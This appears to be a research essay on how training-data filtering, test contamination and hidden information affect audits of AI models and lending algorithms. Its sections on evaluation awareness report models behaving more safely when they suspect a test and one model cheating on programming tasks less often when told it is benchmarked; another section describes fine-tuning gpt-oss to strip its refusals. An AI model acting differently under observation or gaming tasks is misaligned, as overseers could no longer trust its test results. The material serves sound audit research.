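Even an independent test can mislead an auditor who looks only at the average. In the protein experiment, one family of viruses accounted for over three quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral proteins. When the task was to predict the effects of mutations, scores for some other families hardly changed. The average for all viruses could lead the auditor to assume that the filter had worked equally well on each of them.

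### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss-120b's training data and trained the model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it as an attacker might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method and assume a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. They then trained it on biology tasks and on using a web browser. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. After the extra training, it did better than the human experts, who scored about 20%.

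On the cybersecurity tasks, by contrast, the original model never refused, and further training hardly improved its scores, so refusals don't explain its low scores on the hardest tasks. The researchers attributed those scores to general weaknesses such as poor time management and trouble with tools.

The study is less informative about filtering. OpenAI had removed hazardous biology documents with a filter it had already used for GPT-4o, and had also roughly halved the text from several other biology datasets. To measure the effect of that cut, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the cut. The two did about equally well on biology, so the cut apparently made little difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the hazardous documents.

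The researchers also did not try adding the filtered documents back, which they acknowledge might have improved the model further. An attacker with the relevant papers might therefore do better than OpenAI's "worst case". But the study did let the model browse, so it covers some of the information users could supply.

### What developers disclose

Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and reported that the final version had similar abilities. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results for the released version, so the numbers in the two documents don't match exactly. A reader who compares scores across the two could mistake a difference between versions for an effect of training.

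Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers use some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed developers' public statements in 2025 and found none that explained precisely what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this, which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright.

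Safety documents in 2026 still report tests of dangerous knowledge. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) assesses the model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Grok 4.20 comes in two modes, and a score from one may not apply to the other. To interpret a low score in any such document, readers need to know which version the developer tested, whether it could refuse, whether it had access to search, and what the developer had filtered out of the training data.

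### Has a filter misled an audit?

There seems to be no documented case of an auditor clearing a filtered model that later turned out to be dangerous. The closest example involves Evo 2, a model trained on DNA rather than text. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. The model then did very badly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses, scoring 0.034 on a scale where 0 means no relationship with laboratory results and 1 means perfect agreement. In earlier work, researchers had treated this low score as evidence that the model had learned little about the subject.

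In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on viral genomes for about 29 hours on one chip. Its score rose to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. They also trained a probe on the activations of the model without fine-tuning, and it reached 0.159. They concluded that the model already contained knowledge that the ordinary test had missed.

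The probe is weaker evidence than its score of 0.159 suggests, because much of that score probably came from the 5,600 laboratory results the researchers used to train it, and only the rest from what Evo 2 had learned about genomes. When they trained the same kind of probe on a language model that had never been trained on DNA, it still reached about 0.10.

The earlier reading of the low score was too confident, but the mistake had little practical effect. Even the improved predictions agreed only modestly with laboratory results, and Wei and colleagues don't think anyone could easily exploit them.

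## Can a model trained without harmful text still recognise harm?

Besides dangerous science, many developers remove insults, threats and pornography from training data to make their models less likely to produce similar material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model whose developers filtered out "not safe for work" content and plan to add detectors for individual kinds of harm. But auditors often need models that can recognise such material, and a model that has seen very little of it may do so poorly.

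Auditors use models to sort text into harmful and harmless, and to grade other models' answers. They also ask a model whether its own answer was harmful, or look for a warning in its written reasoning. Probes depend on recognition too, because they work only if harmful and harmless text produce consistently different activations. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained a probe on 500 comments at each layer of a small language model, then kept the layer where the probe best separated toxic comments from the rest. If toxic and harmless comments produce similar activations at every layer, even the best of these probes will detect toxicity poorly.

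### Training on less toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) made the first large measurement of this effect in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They scored the documents in C4, a large collection of web pages, with Perspective API, a tool that rates text from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be profane, insulting or threatening. For each of five thresholds, they removed every document that scored above it and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest.

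To measure toxic output, the researchers gave each model prompts and had Perspective API rate the responses. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive text and tested it on new ones. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all the documents.

| Documents removed | Share of documents kept | Change in toxic output | Change in recognition of toxicity |
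|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Scores below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output and reduced recognition by only 5.2%. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples of hate speech. Scores on its two test sets fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6, while scores on the other two test sets fell by less than two points. An auditor who tested the filtered model on easy examples would have noticed hardly any difference.

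The strictest filter also removed 39% of the documents, so the model may have done worse partly because it had less to learn from. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because recognition improved when Longpre and colleagues removed more than half of the documents for poor writing quality instead of toxicity. It also improved on all four test sets when they removed the least toxic documents.

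The figures for toxic output are less reliable than those for recognition, because Perspective API both selected the documents to remove and scored the results. If it misses some kind of insult, that kind stays in the training data and also goes uncounted in the results.

Every model in the recognition test had extra training on labelled examples of the task, but this did not fully make up for the missing text. The experiment does not show how well a filtered model would do without that training if an auditor asked it whether a comment was toxic.

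### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of offensive content, to a fixed amount of C4, which they treated as almost clean. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained a model with about a billion parameters twice on each mixture. The models became steadily better at detecting toxic statements as the 4chan share rose.

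To look for the cause, the researchers compared models trained with no 4chan posts to models trained with 25% 4chan posts. They fitted a separate probe to each attention head, one of several hundred components that pass information between words. The probes' average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher in the models trained with 4chan posts. The gain was small, but these models also had more heads where the probe did especially well, which are the heads an auditor would choose.

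Li and colleagues think that filtering leaves a model with a blurred representation of toxicity. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Each *v* is a direction of length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for crime reporting. A probe along the toxicity direction will then respond to a harmless crime report 80% as strongly as to an equally clear case of toxicity, and the auditor will get many false alarms.

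The researchers tested this idea in a tiny network that had to fit twelve patterns into four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and became less so as the researchers added examples. This result makes the explanation plausible for toxicity in a language model, where it is much harder to count the concepts and measure their overlap.

A clearer direction should also make toxic behaviour easier to change. Li and colleagues tested this with steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. In the table, toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower numbers are better throughout.

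| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
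| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained on some 4chan posts was more toxic than the C4 model before steering and less toxic after it, at every steering strength. However, strong steering also damaged its general ability more. A fairer comparison is between versions with similar prediction errors, such as the 4chan model with medium steering and the C4 model with strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on the ToxiGen prompts (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on the other set (14.3 against 13.3).

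When 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again, though it stayed below that of the C4 model. With strong steering, deliberate attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful prompts against the 4chan model and 46% against the C4 model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An auditor who compared the two models straight after their first training would have preferred the C4 model. If the developer then applied steering, that preference would probably have been wrong.

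### Refusing harmful requests

A model may also need to recognise harm in order to refuse to help with it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web pages for safety and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of them. They then gave all the models the same training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so they next fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

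| Original training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web pages, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages, plus riskier ones rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why certain things are harmful | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the models slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues argue that this is because a model that has never been trained on unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it. The improvement from rewritten pages fits that explanation, but the experiment measured compliance rather than whether the models recognised harm. The safest pages also differ from the rest in subject and style, which could account for some of the five-point difference.

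The timing of the test mattered a great deal. Before the mathematics training, models trained on unfiltered pages and models trained with the added safety material both refused nearly every harmful request, so an auditor who tested them only at that point would have thought them equally safe.

Several of the same researchers later tested recognition more directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They started some models on safe text alone and added the rewritten pages and refusals after 20% or 60% of training. Other models were trained on this material from the start, or never. Before any instruction training, the models never trained on it were the most likely to continue a harmful prompt in a harmful way.

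The researchers also trained probes to tell safe web pages from unsafe ones. The probes did better when the rewritten material had appeared earlier in training. The effect was slight unless the developers had also marked harmful passages with a special tag, which made the separation much cleaner. A developer who wants auditors to be able to detect harm from a model's activations may therefore do better to label some harmful text than to delete it all.

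Probes worked best when the material was included from the start of training, but the models usually behaved most safely in ordinary use when it was introduced after 20% or 60% of training. Starting earlier also gave the model more of the material, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge.

### Removing knowledge and removing a tendency

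These results seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering left models with little knowledge of dangerous biology even after heavy fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on what the developer is trying to remove. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of a model's training documents, whereas a tendency to be offensive or to attempt whatever a user asks requires no precise knowledge.

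A model that has never read about a particular virus has little chance of guessing how to grow it, but a model can write a cruel message without having read one, because it knows the ordinary words and can follow instructions. Deleting examples of cruelty doesn't remove either ability, and may leave the model less able to notice that a message is cruel.

O'Brien and colleagues supported this idea by attacking models from Maini and colleagues' project. The filtered models were not consistently harder to corrupt through fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones, and they produced the unwanted behaviour when prompts contained a few examples of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

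In *No Safe Dose* (2026), an image generator trained on no unsafe images still produced unsafe ones 16.6% of the time, apparently by combining elements that were harmless separately. Further training on only safe images raised the rate to 25.3%. It also raised the rate in models whose original data had included some unsafe images, but by less.

Filtering can still weaken a model's harmful tendencies. The strictest filter in Longpre and colleagues' experiment halved toxic output. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a study of very small language models, found that dropping the 3.4% of training sentences that were toxic or hateful significantly reduced social bias. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences did not reduce bias as much, so the improvement did not come simply from having less data. The other experiments cast doubt on whether such improvements survive further training or a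 determined attack.

O'Brien and colleagues present their explanation as speculation, and the evidence for it comes from projects that used different models, filters and attacks. A stronger test would remove scientific facts from one copy of a model and toxic text from another, then attack both in the same way. Auditors still have reason to treat the two kinds of filter differently. A model that fails a virology test even after serious fine-tuning probably lacks the knowledge, whereas one that rarely insults anyone may start to do so after the next round of training.

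### Recognising a subject the model never learned

Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of training data and tested whether the resulting models could still recognise it. They trained probes to distinguish medical words from other words in a text. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the difference was smaller for larger models.

They then taught their largest models to refuse health questions but keep answering everyday requests. On new questions, the model trained without individual medical words refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without becoming noticeably more likely to refuse everyday requests. A second version, which could read the medical words during training but never learned to predict them, refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

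This counts against the claim that a model has to learn about a subject before it can recognise or refuse it. It does not overturn the findings on toxicity, and Rathi and Radford offer a reason for the difference. Medical text is full of terms the filtered model has never been trained on, so the model only has to learn to refuse when the words are unfamiliar. Toxic text is mostly made up of words that also appear in harmless text, so unfamiliarity helps the model much less.

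The same shortcut would limit what an auditor could learn. Rathi and Radford found that probes trained on their filtered models could tell medicine from everything else but did badly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. In a model trained without virology, a probe might therefore detect that a question is about viruses but not whether the user wants to make a vaccine or a weapon. A model that refuses whatever is unfamiliar might also refuse questions about obscure but harmless subjects, and a test on everyday requests would not reveal this.

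Results were worse when Rathi and Radford removed whole documents. The resulting model refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions. This may be because documents that pass such a filter still contain some medical words, which would make it harder for the model to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text. O'Brien and colleagues and Anthropic both removed whole documents, so the encouraging results from removing individual words may not apply to their models.

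All the experiments that tested recognition used language models with fewer than two billion parameters. Much larger models may learn to recognise harm from the few examples that a filter misses, or from news reports and novels that describe it. Rathi and Radford's probes improved with model size, but the experiments on toxicity do not show whether recognition would recover in the same way.

### Using a separate judge

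An auditor can use a separate, unfiltered model to recognise harm instead of relying on the filtered one. Researchers in most of these studies did this. Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals, and Sam and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label web pages as safe or unsafe. This largely solves the problem for classifying text, since an auditor who can see the filtered model's answers can still check whether they are toxic.

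The judge may have gaps of its own, particularly if its developer also filtered its training data. Judges also differ in what they classify as harmful. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares filters for training data with guard models, which check text for safety. The filters let through an advertisement for cannabis sweets that two guard models labelled unsafe and a third labelled controversial. Auditors who each relied on a different one of these tools could get quite different results. People should therefore check a sample of the judgments.

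A separate judge helps much less when the auditor needs a model to report on itself. Suppose a model drafts a letter that turns out to be part of a fraud. The judge can identify the fraud, but not whether the model recognised it while writing. If the auditor asks and the model answers no, it may be concealing something, or it may know too little about fraud to have noticed. The second explanation is more likely for a model trained without descriptions of fraud, so its denial is weaker evidence about its honesty. None of the experiments above tested filtered models' reports on their own answers, so it is uncertain how much worse those reports would be.

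A judge can't fix a probe either. It can supply labels for training one, as GPT-4o-mini did for Sam and colleagues, but labels help little if the audited model's activations hardly differ between harmful and harmless text. The auditor could instead probe the judge as it reads the same text, but that would show how the judge represents the text, not how the model that wrote it does.

The difference matters most when an answer looks harmless. If a model hides a flaw in a long program, a judge may read the program and find nothing wrong. A probe on the model that wrote it might still detect that the model was representing the code as sabotage, but only if the model had learned a reasonably distinct representation of sabotage. An auditor should therefore check that the probe responds to known examples of the harm in that particular model, including difficult ones like those in DynaHate, before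 relying on a negative result.

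## When does withholding information make an audit more reliable?

Some information makes an audit less reliable if the model has it, and the clearest example is the test itself. A model trained on a test's questions and answers can repeat the answers without being able to work them out. Auditors can still use a test that is kept out of the training data because they have their own copy, whereas a lender that never records race has no race data to give its auditors.

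### How much a leaked test inflates a score

Contamination occurs when test material gets into a model's training data. This happens easily because researchers publish many tests on the web and developers train on huge collections of web pages. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small language model averaged 42.5% on six tests after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples, and 61.2% after fine-tuning on 1.2 million. With 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the tests, it averaged 53.3%, so a few thousand leaked examples produced more than half the gain that came from the much larger clean dataset.

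Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, isolated how much seeing the answers to a test raises a model's score. Each task had four choices and no clues to the right one. Singh trained one copy of a model on the answers to half of the tasks and another copy on the answers to the other half, then compared the two copies on every task. The copies scored about 25%, the same as guessing, on tasks whose answers they hadn't seen, and 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher on tasks whose answers they had seen, depending on the model and the type of task. Rewording the questions barely reduced this advantage, so an auditor can't fix a leaked test by paraphrasing it. The advantage also varied too much for an auditor to correct a suspicious score by subtracting a standard amount.

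*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for contamination in four models that anyone can download. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the correct answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base copied a spelling mistake from one of the programming problems.

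Marking every leaked question wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 tests from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. Two of the other models lost less than two points.

That correction is harsh because it assumes that ERNIE could not have answered any leaked question correctly without the leak. The last column below gives its score on only the questions that had not leaked, calculated from the published figures.

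| Test | Questions leaked | Original score | Leaked questions marked wrong | Remaining questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the questions it had not recited as on those it had. It may be good at school science and mathematics, or it may have trained on those questions too without reciting them. Because the test has leaked, an auditor would need new questions to find out which.

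### Canary strings and private tests

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that test designers put in their files. Developers can search for it and delete any document that contains it. *BetterBench* (2024) describes how the string can also show whether a developer trained on the files anyway. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably seen documents that contained it.

The designers of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced canary strings in 2022. The practice works only if developers cooperate, and *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could both reproduce the BIG-bench string. The models may have learned it without seeing the answers, because blog posts about testing also contain it. Google searches its data for the test questions themselves, which can also catch copies that lack the string. Many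 test designers never adopted canaries. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), four widely used tests, ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, have none.

It is safer to keep some questions private, and *Excess Separability* recommends that designers set aside a random share before publishing the rest. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably trained on the public ones. With 1,000 questions in each set and scores near 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the comparison would detect a ten-point inflation but could easily miss a two-point one.

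*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, combines the two methods by attaching a canary string to each of its private questions. But it publishes the same string with its public files, so a model that reproduces it may have seen only those files. If the private questions had a separate string, a model reproducing it would be a clearer sign of a leak.

Private questions also lose some of their secrecy when an auditor tests a model through a company's own service, because the company receives the questions.

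### Keeping the answers private

A company that recognises an auditor's questions can answer them fairly and go on treating its customers unfairly. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, ask what an auditor can do about this. In their setup, the company uses one set of decisions for its customers and sends the auditor another. The auditor checks whether the answers are fair, meaning that the demographic parity gap is zero, and whether they are believable, meaning that they could have come from a model the auditor would expect for this task.

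The main result is that the second check is useless if the company knows how the auditor decides what is believable. The company can then pass by choosing answers that are both fair and believable. The proof assumes only that such answers exist. If they did not, the auditor would know the company was unfair without asking it anything.

The auditor therefore needs private knowledge. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest a set of cases for which the auditor has collected the right answers independently. The believable models are those that disagree with these answers less than some threshold:

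H_a = {h : L(h, D_a) < τ}

Here *h* is a model, D_a is the auditor's data, L measures the disagreement and τ is the threshold. The company may see the questions but not the auditor's answers.

Suppose the auditor asks about 100 applicants from each of two groups. The company's real model approves 70 from group 1 and 50 from group 0, and it disagrees with the auditor's answers in 24 of the 200 cases. Twelve of those are group 0 applicants it wrongly rejected. To look fair, the company must approve 20 more people from group 0. If it picks them at random from the 50 it rejected, about 5 of the new approvals will correct errors and 15 will add them, so it will disagree with the auditor in 34 cases, or 17%. An auditor with a threshold of 15% would catch it. But a company that knew the auditor's answers would approve the 12 wrongly rejected people first, then 8 others, so it would disagree in only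 20 cases and look more accurate than before.

Under the paper's assumptions, the method can't detect the optimal manipulation if the auditor's own answers are already equal between the groups. In experiments with celebrity photographs and US census data, companies could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Giving the auditor more cases, up to 5,000, eliminated the hidden gap in only one of the three tasks shown, recognising whether someone was smiling. Honest models rarely make mistakes on that task, so the auditor can set a strict threshold. Repayment is much harder to predict, as Coots and colleagues found with their models, so a lender could probably hide more.

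The company also has to know or guess which group each person belongs to, perhaps from their names. Gillis and Spiess advise regulators to keep their test borrowers secret, which makes cheating harder for the same reason.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently during a test even if its developer never instructed it to. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found that this ability grew with model size across 15 models (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*).

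Auditors usually look for evaluation awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but models often recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and the newer Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. However, the rate at which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

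Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six open models. Probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations in every model, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The test prompts also differed from the conversations in subject and style, so the probes may have detected those differences as well as awareness.

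Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it thought it was being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the ten probes or two other kinds of method they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's activations. Auditors therefore can't count on detecting and correcting for test awareness that doesn't appear in a model's reasoning.

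Suspecting a test can make a model look safer than it is. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous tasks where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The tasks that raised suspicion may also have had more obvious dangers, which could explain some of the difference. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that changed only the prompt. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a programming task in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt called the task part of "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence made little difference for the previous version. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single task.

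Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test did not significantly change its behaviour. Telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results, and telling it the wrong purpose made them substantially worse. The effect of knowing the purpose may explain the Fable result, because the added sentence revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. An auditor who can't disguise a test may still get useful results by hiding what it measures.

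### Removing text about tests and safety research

Training data can teach models what auditors look for. Under a 2023 proposal, developers would remove text about AI safety research, and perhaps all machine-learning papers, from that data. To deceive its overseers, a model needs information about whether they are testing it, what behaviour they want to see, and how they might read its activations. Deception should be harder without that information.

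The proposal has drawbacks. A model trained without safety research can't help much with such research, although developers could test the model first and teach it the subject afterwards. Removing machine-learning papers might also weaken the model's general abilities. And a capable model might infer the missing information from what remains, as the models that identified Paris from distances did.

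Removing such text also changes how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI. They then asked each model thousands of questions about what it would do in imaginary situations, such as whether it would avoid being shut down. Each question offered a good and a harmful action. For about two thirds of the questions, they had written documents about AIs in similar situations and added them to the training data of two of the models.

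| Change to the training data | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The difference persisted after further training to follow instructions and behave safely. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unchanged data. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had seen too few examples of how an AI should act when the stakes are high. Maini and colleagues made a similar argument about unsafe web pages.

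The 9% is partly contaminated, because the added documents described the test situations and the right choice in each. The 6% is better evidence, since those questions had no matching documents. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions, so the trained model may still have learned which answers score well on this kind of test. The experiment did not measure whether removing text made a model easier to audit. Training on documents also can't prevent every kind of misbehaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), training on invented documents did not stop a model that had learned to cheat on its tasks from misbehaving more widely.

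*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests a newer, narrower version of the proposal, which removes details of specific training environments, tests and monitoring methods. This is closer to keeping an exam paper secret. General writing about deceptive AI is not a test, and a model that has never read any may be worse at recognising deception, as some filtered models were at recognising insults. Withholding information helps an audit when it hides the test itself, including its answers, its purpose or how the auditor monitors the model, and when the auditor keeps a copy of what was removed. A developer that deletes these documents without keeping a copy can't check whether the model has learned the same details from another source.

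The case for the narrower filter still rests mainly on argument, as Cam acknowledges. The filter also wouldn't hide everything, because Donnelly and colleagues' model recognised tests from how the questions looked. An auditor who wants to hide a test from such a model also has to make it resemble ordinary use.

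## How can a model be kept uninformed while its auditors stay informed?

A lender can keep withheld information for its auditors fairly easily, since the information may be a single column in a spreadsheet. This is harder for the developer of a language model, which may have removed millions of documents and trained only one version of the model. In both cases someone has to hold the information, and every choice of holder has drawbacks.

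### Training with the attribute, then neutralising it

A lender can train a model on applicants' race, then hide race when the model makes predictions. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed training on every input, including the sensitive attribute, then replacing each person's value for that attribute with the average when making predictions. They tried this on data from a US programme that predicts which unemployed people will need help finding work. They say the method removes proxy effects and preserves more accuracy than banning every contentious input.

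In the worked example, training with R recovers the true equation, 10 + 6R, with a coefficient of zero on the district. The average of R is 0.5, so the finished model scores everyone 10 + 6 × 0.5 = 13, and the gap of 2.16 disappears. If the district instead predicts risk because a large employer there has closed, training with R gives the district its full coefficient of 3.6, and the gap stays. The method removes only the differences that come from using the district as a proxy for R.

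An auditor can also measure how much proxy use changes each person's score by comparing the neutralised model with a blind one. In the example, the blind model scores people in the district 1.8 points higher than the neutralised model does, and everyone else 1.8 points lower.

The neutralised model is less accurate than the blind model, with an average error of 3 points compared with 1.92. It also understates the risk of everyone in group 1 and overstates the risk of everyone in group 0, so an auditor who checked calibration by group would find larger errors than before.

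Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, developed a similar method called "train-then-mask". The developer trains the most accurate model it can with all the inputs, sets the sensitive attribute to the same value for everyone, and shifts all the scores by the constant that gives the best accuracy on a separate sample. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between two groups' rates of positive predictions for linear models.

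| Data | Attribute used | Attribute left out | Train-then-mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (predicting income) | 17.0 | 16.3 | 9.2 |
| German credit | 26 | 23 | 19 |
| COMPAS (predicting reoffending) | 35 | 22 | 20 |

Train-then-mask lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point compared with using the attribute. On the Adult data, leaving gender out hardly changed the gap, while masking it nearly halved the gap.

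The method works less well when an input's effect depends on the group. Suppose a model learns that risk is 10 + 6RZ, so the district matters only for group 1. If the lender fixes R at 0, everyone scores 10 and there is no gap. Fixing R at 1 gives a gap of 3.6, and fixing it at 0.5 gives a gap of 1.8. Ghili and colleagues prove their guarantee only for models that would rank two members of the same group in the same order if both belonged to a different group. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition. The researchers counted how often a model ranked two members of the same group in the opposite order from the most accurate model. For neural networks on the German data, masking reduced these reversals from 32.5% of pairs to 26.4%, while it eliminated them for linear models.

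Neutralising removes some kinds of bias in the records but not others. If past discrimination added the same amount to the recorded risk of everyone in group 1, the coefficient on R absorbs that amount and neutralising removes it. But if debt collectors recorded missed payments more strictly in the district, the district's coefficient absorbs the bias, and it stays in the scores.

The biggest obstacle for US lenders is legal. Using race in training could invite a claim of disparate treatment, and the ban on asking about race would force most lenders to train with imputed race, which makes the method much less effective. If the imputed attribute is right for 80% of each group and its errors are unrelated to the district, training gives the district a coefficient of 2.65 instead of zero. Neutralising the imputed attribute then reduces the gap only from 2.16 to 1.59.

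### Keeping the attribute in separate hands

A simpler arrangement withholds applicants' race from the model's developers. The compliance team holds a file of applicants' racial groups, the developers send it the model's scores, and it sends back the gap between groups. This costs little, and the US self-test exception allows it. However, both teams answer to the same managers, and repeated questions can reveal individuals. If the compliance team reports that 412 of 1,000 applicants belong to a group, and then reports 411 after one woman is removed, the developers know she belongs to that group.

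In *Fairer machine learning in the real world* (2017), Veale and Binns proposed giving the sensitive data to a trusted third party, which could look for discrimination on a firm's behalf. An outsider has less reason to hide a bad result than the firm does. But somebody has to pay the third party and secure its records, and applicants have to trust it with their answers. In Europe, Article 4a's ban on access by other parties may rule out this arrangement.

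Encryption can reduce the need for trust. In *Blind Justice* (2018), Kilbertus and colleagues used secure multi-party computation, in which several organisations calculate a result together without showing one another their data. A simplified version splits each applicant's attribute into two random-looking numbers, one for the lender and one for the regulator. The last two digits of their sum give the attribute.

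| Applicant | Attribute | Lender's number | Regulator's number | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 37 | 64 | Approved |
| B | 0 | 82 | 18 | Rejected |
| C | 1 | 5 | 96 | Approved |

Neither organisation can learn anyone's group from its own column. To count the approved members of group 1, the lender adds its numbers for A and C and gets 42. The regulator adds its own and gets 160, then drops the hundred to get 60. The two results add up to 102, and they drop the hundred again, so the count is 2. With thousands of applicants, they would use a much larger limit than 100.

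The arrangement fails if the lender and the regulator pool their columns, and it can't detect false answers from applicants. It also limits the auditor to calculations that both sides have agreed to run, so an auditor who notices something odd can't inspect the records directly.

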